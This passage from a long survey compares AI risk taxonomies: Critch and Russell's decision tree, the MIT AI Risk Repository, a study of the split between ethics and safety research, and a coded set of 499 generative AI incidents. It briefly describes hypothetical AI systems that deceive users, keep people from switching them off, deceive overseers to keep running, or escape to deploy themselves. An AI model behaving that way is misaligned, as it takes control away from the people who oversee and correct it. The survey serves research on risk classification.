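| Environment | People run a program that they received in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes the one bit that keeps a system friendly |
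| Independently | A system improves itself and comes to pursue its own goals | AI systems that are safe individually become dangerous as a group |

Critch and Russell call this scheme useful but not exhaustive, because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. If several companies build systems for different purposes and the systems do damage together, there may be no shared intention to compare the result with. In the flash crash, for example, each trading program may have done what its owner wanted.

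However, Critch and Russell's summary of Yampolskiy's scheme omits the cause he calls "independently", which is where he put groups of AI systems. He gave such groups only one sentence and had collaborating systems in mind, so the objection still applies to rival traders' programs. He also acknowledged that most of the problems would fit several cells, and listed each where he thought it most likely to occur.

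### One type, two very different harms

Critch and Russell tell two stories under Type 1. In the first, scientists publish a free program that answers questions about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Courts and regulators struggle to ban this because the information is publicly available. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. People discuss the arrests on social media, the program learns from their posts, and those arrested find it even harder to get a job.

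The other story is about a "production web". Competing firms sell software that advises managers, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. At first most people are better off, since goods are cheap and severance packages are generous. But the automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they can operate without outside input. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies don't serve humanity, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low. Humanity may manage to shut the companies down but suffer decades of hardship as a result, or it may have to fight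 them, or die out.

A list of harms would separate these stories. Shelby and colleagues would probably put the hiring program under allocative harm, while extinction would fall under loss of life in the AIAAIC list. Critch and Russell group them because no single institution is accountable for either. They also see the harms as similar, since the hiring program takes power away from some people and the production web takes it away from everyone.

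Critch published an earlier version of the production web in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He varied the plot to show how little the outcome depends on any one company. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another, and in a third the banks automate instead of falling behind. The ending is always the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person soon catches up. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure. Critch proposes giving every system a strong preference against pushing humans aside and reducing the competitive pressure, two remedies he considers complementary.

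Risks of the same type may have the same remedies. A single employer who stopped using the hiring program would do little to break the cycle, and a single company that refused to automate would go out of business, so both problems require rules that bind everyone. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. A regulator can test food for traces of lead that no diner could taste in a single meal, and so protect people from slow damage to their mental health. Critch and Russell also want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact around the world, and a new technical discipline to help those institutions interpret what they observe.

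These remedies have less in common in their details. Reports on who uses very large amounts of computing power could help a government notice a production web, but a program that predicts arrests might run on modest machines. A ban on employers considering predicted arrests would interrupt the hiring cycle but not affect automated mining.

The classification also doesn't record how severe a harm is. Its only threshold is harm on the scale of a society, so the flash crash, the unfair hiring and the end of humanity are all Type 1, even though people reversed the flash crash and extinction would be permanent. None of the five questions is about who is harmed, so an agency that wanted to find every harm to job seekers would have to search all six types.

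### Who counts as a creator

The hiring story doesn't fit Type 1 perfectly. One team of scientists made the program, so a strict reader could answer yes to the first question and reach Type 2 or 3 instead. The diagram in *TASRA* defines Type 1 more broadly, as harm where nobody is uniquely accountable for a technology's creation or use, but the question mentions only creation. Two careful readers could therefore classify the story differently, which a tree of yes-or-no questions should prevent.

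Misuse raises the same difficulty. Critch and Russell's discussion of criminal weaponization includes a delivery drone that someone adapts to carry explosives, although the drone's makers meant no harm. The example fits that category if the person who adapts the drone counts as a creator. But a fraudster who calls pensioners with ordinary voice software has created nothing. Taken literally, the questions would put a nationwide wave of such calls under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the software company had expected. Shah and colleagues ask about the user, so the calls are plainly misuse in their scheme.

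### Where a misaligned system belongs

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several schemes that have a category for misaligned or "rogue" AI, but Critch and Russell's scheme has none. They thought most research on large-scale risks had focused on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to include harm from systems that do what their users want but interact badly or are misused.

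Suppose a system passes every test and then, once in use, pursues its own goals and does enormous damage. The type depends on the people who made it:

| The makers | Type |
|---|---|
| Several groups contributed parts, and none was primarily accountable | 1 |
| They thought it was a minor research prototype | 2 |
| They expected great benefits and no serious danger | 3 |
| They knew about the danger and released it anyway | 4 |
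| They built it for an army as a weapon, and it turned on its own side | 6 |

The same technical fault could occur in every row of the table. Critch and Russell discuss alignment mainly under Type 3, explaining how a system trained on user feedback might deceive users, create problems that make them depend on it, or keep them from switching it off. A researcher who studied these failures by collecting only Type 3 cases would miss most of the rows.

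Type 4 is especially awkward because its name, "willful indifference", suits a reckless developer but not a careful one who knowingly took a risk. *TASRA* opens with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone who signed it presumably expects AI to pose a substantial risk to society. If such an executive's company worked hard on safety and still failed, the tree would classify the harm as Type 4, just as it does for the company that ignored its employees' complaints.

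People in a company may also have different expectations. In the story about automated experiments, some employees see the harm while their managers don't act. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how teams and levels of a hierarchy can share responsibility until no one person is accountable for the outcome. Critch and Russell criticized Yampolskiy for assuming that the creators of a system share one intention, but from the second question on, they make a similar assumption about the people in a company.

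A decision tree about developers can include misalignment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, has an earlier tree for AI technology that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans. One of its questions is whether the developers failed to recognize that the system was misaligned. Another is whether the system went into use without their permission, which covers a system that makes its own deployment a goal and escapes. The paper lists races between developers separately, among social conditions that make the other risks more likely. This makes it possible to record both the fault and the pressure behind it, although the list of conditions isn't exhaustive.

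### When several parties are responsible

"Diffusion of responsibility" covers two situations that logicians distinguish. In one, more than one party is responsible at once. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by stopping, so both are responsible. This kind of diffusion can lead to what *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls a "circle of blame".

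Suppose instead that there are three factories, and that pollution from any two is enough to kill the fish. If all three pollute, none of them could have saved the fish alone, so by the same standard nobody is responsible, which is a responsibility gap. Critch and Russell would put both cases under Type 1, since no unified group is primarily accountable in either. But a court could save the fish by stopping either factory in the first case, and would have to stop at least two in the second. Only the three-factory case is structural under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a change by one party would have made no difference.

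AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using other software, involve many such parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a "many-hands problem" under the EU's AI Act, in which control and knowledge are so scattered that nobody has a complete view of the risks. Other companies often make the tools that agents use, and the Act doesn't count these companies as providers of either general-purpose models or AI systems. If more AI products work this way, the answer to the first question will more often be no. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge against gaps in the other five types, so it partly serves as an "other" category, and it could become the largest of the six.

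Hendrycks and colleagues' scenario of a race, a leak and an attack could go under three of the six types. An investigator who held the racing company primarily accountable might call the attack Type 4. One who blamed an attacker who had modified the system would call it Type 5, and one who thought nobody was primarily accountable would call it Type 1. Each would count the attack only once, which is an advantage over a list that puts it under three headings, but would leave part of the chain out of the record. An engineer's fault tree would connect the race, the leak and the attacker with an AND gate, showing that removing any one of them would have prevented the attack.

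## The MIT AI Risk Repository: 1,725 risks classified twice

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies each risk twice, once by cause and once by subject, whereas Critch and Russell's tree puts each harm under a single type. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the repository, and the journal *Patterns* published the project's paper, *The AI risk repository*, in March 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository consists of a database that links each risk to a quotation and a page number, plus two taxonomies for sorting the entries.

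### From 17,288 articles to 1,725 risks

The team wanted documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, so they left out lists limited to one industry or one kind of risk. Their searches found 17,288 articles. Two people screened titles and abstracts, using a program that learned from their choices which articles to show next. They stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant ones. This search and a first round of expert advice produced 43 documents. Recommendations up to December 2025 added 31, for a total of 74. These include most of the lists in the earlier sections, among them three DeepMind versions, Shelby and colleagues' harms, the AIAAIC taxonomy and Critch and Russell's tree.

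The team copied every category and subcategory from these documents, keeping the original wording where they could, and arrived at 1,725 "risks". Each risk in the repository is therefore a category or subcategory from an existing document, such as "Privacy risks" or "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information".

The team classified 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Most of the rest gave too little detail or didn't describe a risk. One list, for example, included "Governance - Regulation" without explaining what was dangerous about regulation. A single person coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. The coders followed the source's wording and tried not to guess what its authors meant, which matters a good deal for the results.

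### The causal taxonomy and the domain taxonomy

The causal taxonomy, which the team developed from Yampolskiy's scheme, has three factors with three levels each. The percentages are shares of the coded risks.

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human, 38% | AI, 42% | Other, 20% |
| Intent: whether the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | Other, 30% |
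| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | Other, 25% |

"Other" covers both risks that fit both main levels and risks whose description is unclear, so readers can't use the 20 percent with that label to estimate how common joint causes are. The team concedes that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from the two together. It also concedes that the division by timing is a simplification, because developers now retrain and update models that are already in use.

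The repository uses "intentional" more broadly than usual. On the lawyers' scale of five degrees, it covers oblique intent as well as intent. A firm that replaces its clerks with software and expects them to lose their jobs causes the loss intentionally, even if it regrets the loss. The goal can also belong to an AI system. If a system deceives its overseers so that it can keep running, the coders would count that as intentional, although no human wanted it. The 35 percent of risks coded as intentional therefore includes some that don't come from malicious people, and only about 23 percent of all the risks are both human and intentional.

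The domain taxonomy extends DeepMind's 2022 list to seven domains and 24 subdomains. Each risk went into the one subdomain that fitted it best, even if others also fitted.

| Domain | Subdomains, with shortened names | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy & security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
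| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
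| AI system safety, failures & limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, which criticized the repository for mixing cause and effect, covers the most, with 20. DeepMind's 2021 list and the AIAAIC taxonomy each cover 13, Shelby and colleagues' list covers 10, Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources cover 6, and Critch and Russell's tree covers 4. The tree has a place for every society-scale harm, but it matches few subdomains because its branches concern what developers expected and intended, and hardly any subdomain is about that.

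The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks 4.3, while the paper numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3. Anyone who uses the paper with the live database should therefore match the subdomains by name.

### Crossing causes with domains

Three factors with three levels each make 27 combinations of causes, and multiplying these by 24 subdomains makes 648 cells. Even if all 1,480 risks coded by cause also had a domain, each cell would contain only 2.3 risks on average.

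The risks are spread very unevenly across the 27 combinations. About 18 percent (roughly 270) are deliberate human acts after deployment, and about 14 percent (roughly 210) are unintended results of what an AI system does after deployment. Seven combinations have less than 2 percent each.

Leaving out timing reduces the table to 216 cells, and the supplement to *The AI risk repository* lists them all. Here are some of them, as shares of the risks in each subdomain:

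| Subdomain | Human, intentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | All other combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and manipulation | 77% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 75% | 7% | 1% | 17% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 69% | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 1% | 51% | 6% | 42% |
| Lack of robustness | 1% | 3% | 50% | 46% |
| Unfair discrimination | 2% | 0% | 64% | 34% |
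| Compromise of privacy | 12% | 1% | 42% | 45% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 25% | 7% | 13% | 55% |
| Environmental harm | 9% | 0% | 36% | 55% |

Of the 216 cells, 49 are empty. Some are empty almost by definition. The three subdomains for malicious actors contain no risks that a human causes unintentionally, because malice is deliberate. Other cells are empty only because nobody has described a risk that fits them. For example, no coded risk describes an AI system that deliberately works worse for one group than for another, though it isn't hard to imagine one. Some rows also contain too few risks to support strong conclusions. The shares for AI welfare are all thirds, so that row probably consists of three risks.

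The guessing test from the invented table of ten cases also works here. Someone who always guesses that an AI system caused a risk is right 42 percent of the time. Someone who knows the subdomain and guesses its most common entity is right about 68 percent of the time (calculated from the supplement's rounded percentages). Knowing the subdomain raises the score for intent from 35 to about 64 percent, but the score for timing only from 62 to about 65 percent. The subdomains therefore contain much of the information about who causes a risk and whether they expected it, but almost none about when it occurs.

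Two of the domains, "Malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations", are named after sources, but they don't account for most of this. Without them, knowing the subdomain still raises the score for entity from 43 to 64 percent. One reason is that the definitions of other subdomains also include causes, so part of the table is determined before anyone codes a risk. For example, "False or misleading information" covers only what systems generate "inadvertently", and deliberate falsehoods go under malicious actors.

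Still, classifying the risks both ways helps readers find deliberate acts that they would miss by searching only the domain for malicious actors. Only about half of the risks that the coders labeled both human and intentional belong to that domain. About a fifth are attacks on AI systems, which the team put under privacy and security. Others concern companies or governments that use AI to concentrate power.

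### What the coders counted as a cause

The "AI" label often reflects how people write about AI. The coders attributed 71 percent of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI systems and 13 percent to humans, yet the team's notes on this subdomain explain that people program the systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it. For environmental harm, the shares are 46 percent for AI and 29 percent for humans, although people decide to build the data centers. When an author wrote that AI consumes vast amounts of electricity, the coders followed the wording and recorded AI as the cause.

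This undermines the team's suggestion that regulators address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems' actions through technical standards. A bank whose program marks down minority applicants may well need to train the people who built it, even though the repository would probably list the AI system as the cause. And nearly half of the risks attributed to humans are deliberate acts after deployment, such as fraud, which training won't do much to prevent.

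Nobody has established whether other people would code the risks the same way, either. The team checked how often they agreed on which articles to include (21 of 23 in a first trial), but they acknowledge that they have not tested whether outside coders can use the taxonomies reliably. Rao and colleagues compared the team's choices with those of a model, GPT-4o, and only for the domains.

### Whether the domains are harms

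The team presents the two taxonomies as origins and effects. They had found that most existing frameworks either describe how, when or why a risk arises, or list specific hazards and harms without going into their causes. They tried to fit everything into one scheme, but the broad causes and the specific risks didn't fit into each other's categories, so they chose two taxonomies that intersect.

The phrase "hazards and harms" implies that not every domain is an effect. Under the rule from the discussion of Shelby and colleagues' list, a heading names a harm only if it describes damage to somebody even when nothing further happens. Unfair discrimination, compromise of privacy, inequality and environmental harm pass. Competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of robustness and security vulnerabilities fail. Dangerous capabilities also fail, because by the team's definition they lead to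 mass harm only through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a failure. The subdomains that fail contain about 58 percent of the coded risks. A more lenient reading, which counts fraud and "mass harm" as harms because both imply a victim, lowers that share to about 48 percent.

The team added causes as it extended DeepMind's list. When a coder tried that list on the database, the risks that most often didn't fit were system failures, security weaknesses, competition between developers and poor governance. These are all sources of harm or conditions for it, and the team added subdomains for them. At one stage lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain under system capability and safety. The final version places them under malicious actors, although the team noted that such weapons can also malfunction and hurt people unintentionally.

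Competition is classified especially awkwardly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a race between developers as a cause and would look for its effects in crashes or wars. The causal taxonomy has no level for competition. It is instead one of the 24 subdomains in the domain taxonomy, which is supposed to record effects. The coders therefore had to say who causes it, and they chose humans in 65 percent of cases, AI in 10 percent and "other" in 25 percent. As a result, readers can't use the table to look up which harms competition leads to.

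The two taxonomies can also leave out the harm itself. The Philadelphia call is easy to classify by cause (human, intentional, after deployment), and its subdomain is fraud and manipulation. But that subdomain also includes students who hand in a chatbot's essay as their own and people who make sexual images of a woman to humiliate her, and the victims in these cases suffer very different harms. No subdomain covers financial loss or bodily injury. As a result, neither taxonomy records the grandmother's loss of $6,000, and an agency that compensates fraud victims would have to read the entries one by one to find losses like hers.

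### Why the counts are not frequencies

The team did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how one risk affects another. A kind of fraud that happens every day and an AI takeover that has never happened can each be one line in a list. The team warns against reading the 62 percent as evidence that most of the danger from AI comes after deployment. They note that the right balance of attention would depend on how often risks occur and how severe they are.

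The number of risks listed under a subject depends largely on how finely authors divide it. Toxic content accounts for 8 percent of the risks and cyberattacks and weapons for only 5 percent, even though 60 percent of the documents mention cyberattacks and weapons and only 33 percent mention toxic content. Those that do mention toxic content tend to list hate speech, pornography, profanity and so on separately. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, are an even clearer case. They make up about 3 percent of the risks, as many as false or misleading information, but they come from only five documents, while false information appears in more than a third of all the documents.

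Authors also borrow from each other. The repository includes DeepMind's lists from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so it counts leaks of private data again each time DeepMind revised its own work. The agreement between the three lists is hardly independent evidence that leaks are common.

The team included only documents in English, and about half have a corresponding author in the United States or Britain. All but five appeared after 2020. After registering its plan, the team also decided to exclude documents that deal only with sources of risk or with ways of assessing it. This was reasonable because the team was looking for classifications of risks, but it makes the collection a poor basis for estimating how much attention people pay to causes.

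The counts are more useful for finding gaps. AI welfare, the question of whether some AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect, appears in two documents, and multi-agent risks appear in 7 percent. A developer who works through the 24 subdomains before releasing a product may notice a risk that the company's own list leaves out. It doesn't matter much for that purpose whether a heading names a harm or a cause.

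### Ethics papers and safety papers

The repository's coders applied the same two taxonomies to every entry, regardless of who wrote it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* instead starts from two lists, one for AI ethics and one for AI safety, two research communities that often argue over which risks deserve money and attention. The study uses "AI ethics" to mean work on topics such as discrimination, accountability and the effects of systems already in use, and "AI safety" to mean work on topics such as alignment, robustness and loss of control.

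The study covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

One author then read the titles and abstracts in random order and classified each paper twice, first with only the list for the paper's own field and then with both lists combined. Each time, a paper could get up to three risk categories. The ethics list has 60 detailed categories under DeepMind's six areas and keeps DeepMind's descriptions of the mechanisms. The safety list has 56 detailed categories under headings such as "lack of monitoring", "unsafe exploration" and "adversarial attacks". These headings describe what goes wrong in a system or who attacks it, and none mentions a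 victim.

The two fields focus on different risks. "Bias in automated decision-making" is by far the most frequent category in the ethics list, with 843 uses. The most frequent in the safety list, with 282, is "suboptimal modeling choices", which few people would recognize as a danger. Only the ethics papers deal with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only the safety papers deal with systems that improve themselves.

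But the authors also found that the two fields share many concerns: models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor documentation of data, data that change over time, and malicious use. The fields often approach the same problem with different aims. For example, ethics papers treat governance mostly as a way to hold someone liable, while safety papers treat it mostly as a way to keep systems reliable.

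The common ground rarely leads to conversation. The authors had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the full texts and score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They could get the full text of all but 19 papers. Of these, 95.4 percent scored low on both. The remaining 163 fall into three groups:

- 72 combine concerns from both fields without discussing the other field's positions.
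- 59 discuss those positions and also connect the two fields' concerns.
- 32 discuss them mainly to reject them. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

The authors checked 272 of the scores by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 60 percent by chance, κ is 0.5. At first κ was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The authors then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from its scores, and changed their own if the reasons convinced them. This raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the model's reasons influenced the revised scores, the original figures are a better guide to independent agreement.

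The fields also connect more on some topics than on others. None of the 59 papers that connect them is about making systems robust against attacks or unusual data, compared with a fifth of the papers that stay within one field. Papers in all three smaller groups are somewhat more likely than the rest to raise discrimination as a risk and somewhat less likely to offer a method for reducing unfairness, though these differences could be due to chance.

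### What two lists do to the comparison

With separate lists, a comparison of the fields is impossible. The safety list has no category for discrimination, so a safety paper can't be about discrimination, and an ethics paper can't be about an AI system that resists being switched off. The combined list removes this obstacle. But it has many subjects twice, in different words and under different headings. The numbers in this table show how often the author used each category:

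| Subject | In the ethics list | In the safety list |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions nobody can explain | Missing or unsuitable explanations (152), under automation, access and environmental harms | Lack of interpretability (132), under lack of monitoring |
| Unreliable tests of AI | Unreliability of AI benchmarks (46), under misinformation harms | Benchmark inflation and reproduction crises (123), under system misspecification |
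| Data that change after training | Fairness reversal under distribution shifts (31), under discrimination | Data distribution shifts (119), under non-stationary distribution |
| Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards | Jailbreaking and cyberattacks (7), under malicious uses | Jailbreaking (82), under adversarial attacks |

"Fairness reversal" and "data distribution shifts" would both be correct labels for a paper on a loan program that becomes unfair to one group when the economy changes. An annotator who chose the first when a paper used the language of justice and the second when it used the language of statistics would make the fields look further apart than they are. Shuffling the papers and categories, as the study did, doesn't prevent this, because the annotator can still see the vocabulary in the abstract. The study also relied on one annotator for this step, and the authors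 acknowledge that they did not compare the labels with anyone else's.

The lists may affect the measured overlap in another way. Among papers that keep to their own field, ethics papers get 17 percent of their categories from the safety list, while safety papers get 28 percent of theirs from the ethics list. This difference may arise because the ethics list includes poorly performing systems and unreliable benchmarks, technical subjects that a safety paper can cover without discussing ethics. It could also mean that safety researchers are more interested in ethics than ethics researchers are in safety.

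To find out how much of the divide comes from the research and how much from the lists, someone would have to code all 3,555 papers twice, by who gets hurt and by what goes wrong. A paper about speech recognition that fails on a dialect missing from its training data would then get the same two labels whether it came from an ethics conference or a safety laboratory.

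## 499 incidents coded by harm, failure and victim

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents in much this way. All involved generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video). For each incident, they recorded what harm it did, what went wrong and who suffered. The MIT repository lists risks rather than events and does not code for victims.

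The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC archive. Li and colleagues went through both by hand and kept the cases where a generative system was at fault. Two of them practiced on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met occasionally to settle their disagreements. The paper does not report how often they agreed before these meetings.

The coders gave each incident up to two harms, keeping the two most severe if there were more, up to two affected parties and any number of failure modes. In the Philadelphia call, the harms would probably be coded as financial loss and impersonation, the failure mode as malicious use, and the affected party as people other than the user, because the user of the system is the fraudster.

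### The harms and the failures

Nine of the twelve harm categories come from the AIAAIC taxonomy and two from DeepMind's 2023 list. The twelfth, privacy and security, comes from an earlier study of 321 privacy incidents. Li and colleagues count 41 specific harms in these categories, although their results chart shows 48.

| Harm category | Times recorded | Most common harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
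| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualization (46) |
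| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks; denying people a say over their data (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; excessive energy consumption (1 each) |

The counts add up to 802, an average of 1.6 harms per incident. "Overburdening ecosystems" is the only harm Li and colleagues did not find in earlier lists. Their example is magazines that stopped accepting online submissions because they received so many poor machine-written stories.

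The largest category, autonomy harms, has a misleading name. Only one of its 178 harms is a loss of autonomy in the ordinary sense, where a machine takes a decision away from a person. Another 108 are impersonation or identity theft, and 69 are losses of copyright or similar rights, such as the right to one's own likeness. Most of the category therefore consists of people and companies losing control of their faces, voices and work.

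To code the failures, Li and colleagues started with an existing list of engineering faults and used the MIT causal taxonomy to think of others. Many incidents depended on what users did, which the engineering list barely covered, so they added several codes for use. They ended up with 14 failure modes, grouped by the stage at which each arises.

| Stage | Total | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) |
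| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false claims presented as fact (56); output that breaks the norms of the context, such as gibberish (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed safety guardrails (13); failed common sense (2) |
| Release | 9 | Use that the developer did not anticipate (6); too little information about what the model can and can't do (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use, such as relying on unchecked output in professional work (23); contested use, where nobody knows whether AI was involved (7) |

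The four kinds of use add up to 308, not 301, probably because a few incidents involve two kinds. If so, about 60 percent of the incidents involved a failure in use and about 40 percent involved malice.

Coders could list every failure that applied, but they rarely listed more than one. They recorded 557 failures across the 499 incidents, or about 1.1 per incident. One reason may be that they were told to look for the issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned against focusing on this last step in the causal chain. The 14 failure modes also don't include competitive pressure. If a company released a chatbot too early because a rival was about to do the same, and the chatbot then invented a legal precedent, the record would probably list only the hallucination.

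### Harm against failure

Some kinds of harm go overwhelmingly with a single failure mode. Li and colleagues discuss the leading combination for seven of the twelve categories:

| Harm category | Leading failure mode | Typical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Malicious use | Fraudsters imitate a company's executives; someone fakes offensive remarks by a school principal |
| Political and economic | Malicious use | Deepfakes spread false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events |
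| Psychological | Malicious use | Someone makes pornographic images of a person without their knowledge |
| Financial and business | Malicious use | Scams, fraud and extortion that rely on deepfakes |
| Societal and cultural | Undisclosed or unwelcome use | A publisher uses AI art on a book cover; students cheat |
| Privacy and security | Problematic data collection and use | Developers collect personal data from the web for training |
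| Human rights and civil liberties | Hallucination | Someone cites invented cases in court |

The first four rows contain 415 of the 802 harms, and malicious use is the most common failure in each. Sorting the incidents only by harm would therefore split malicious use across four headings, and readers might not notice how much of the damage was deliberate. Sorting only by cause would put 198 incidents under malicious use and group together the executive whose voice was copied, the voters who saw a fake speech, the student in the pornographic image and the pensioner who lost her savings.

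These victims need different kinds of protection. Li and colleagues recommend tools that record where content came from or detect that a machine made it. Such tools could stop a scam, because a finance clerk who learns that the caller isn't really the chief executive won't send the money. They would help the student less, because a sexual image can hurt her even if everyone knows it is fake, as other researchers cited by Li and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues would rather restrict how people make these images. Wherever they could identify the tool used, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. A further objection is that detection may also achieve little against political deepfakes, because spreading false content has always been harder than making it.

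Part of the pattern in the table follows from the definitions. Li and colleagues define malicious use as a bad actor's use of AI to harm others, and their examples are disinformation, fraud, defamation, nonconsensual sexualization and security threats. Most of these closely match headings in their list of harms. "Impersonation" and "political manipulation" also describe an action more than a loss, and both nearly always imply intent, so a coder who chooses either as the harm has little choice but to code the failure as malicious use.

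The court cases are more informative because the phrase "erosion of due process" doesn't imply a hallucination. In 2023, for example, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen admitted that a legal filing contained cases invented by Google's chatbot Bard. Li and colleagues code such incidents as both hallucination and improper use, because the system made up the cases and the user failed to check them. They consider both failures necessary for the harm, so either a more accurate chatbot or a more careful lawyer would have prevented it.

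Li and colleagues put much of their hope in teaching the public what AI can and can't do. They mention a Canadian lawyer who said she hadn't realized that ChatGPT could invent legal cases. Education might well prevent some of the 23 cases of improper use. It would help less with the 198 cases of malicious use, where the user generally understood the system well enough, though it might make potential victims more suspicious.

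### Who was harmed

The third criterion is the affected party. Li and colleagues divide people and organizations by whether they directly and intentionally interacted with the system:

- Those who did are individual users, organizations that use the system, and its developers or deployers.
- Those who did not are other individuals, other organizations, communities (such as visual artists) and society at large.

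Most incidents harmed those who had neither used nor made the system. Autonomy harms fell on outside individuals or organizations in all but one case, and political and economic harms fell on society in all but one. Only reputational harms tended to fall on those who had used or made the system.

Coding the incidents only by harm and failure would not have revealed this. "Financial loss" covers both a user who followed a chatbot's bad tax advice and a pensioner who never used a chatbot, while "malicious use" indicates who caused the harm but not who suffered it. The finding also affects which remedies make sense. Singapore, for instance, has considered safety labels that tell users about an AI product's limits, but Li and colleagues point out that most of the people harmed would never see the label.

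Hallucination was the most frequent failure behind harm to people who used or made the systems, while for every kind of outsider it was either malicious use or undisclosed use. A developer who only tests whether a model's answers are true is therefore mostly protecting customers. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens a common form of accountability, in which those who choose to enjoy a technology's benefits also bear its risks. Customers can stop using a product that harms them, but the subject of a deepfake doesn't have that option and may have to sue. Li and colleagues conclude that developers are unlikely to protect outsiders unless an external body pays or forces them to.

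An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, it also found autonomy harms to be the most common, but unlike in the 499 incidents, the vast majority of its incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious.

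Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. A program that decides on loans mostly affects the applicant, whereas an image generator lets its user make a picture of anyone. A study of 35 incidents with speech generators supports this explanation, since most of those harms also fell on people other than the user. A comparison within Li and colleagues' own data supports it too. Malicious use was the leading failure for systems that produce images, video, audio or a mixture (280 incidents), while hallucination was prominent among the 219 incidents that involved text.

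This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways that could matter:

- **The date.** TIME reports that incidents of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, so a collection with more old cases would contain less malice.
- **The coder.** Language models classified one set and people the other. MIT, which also uses a language model to classify incidents, considers its agreement with experts comparable to the agreement between two experts. However, the pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covered only ten incidents.
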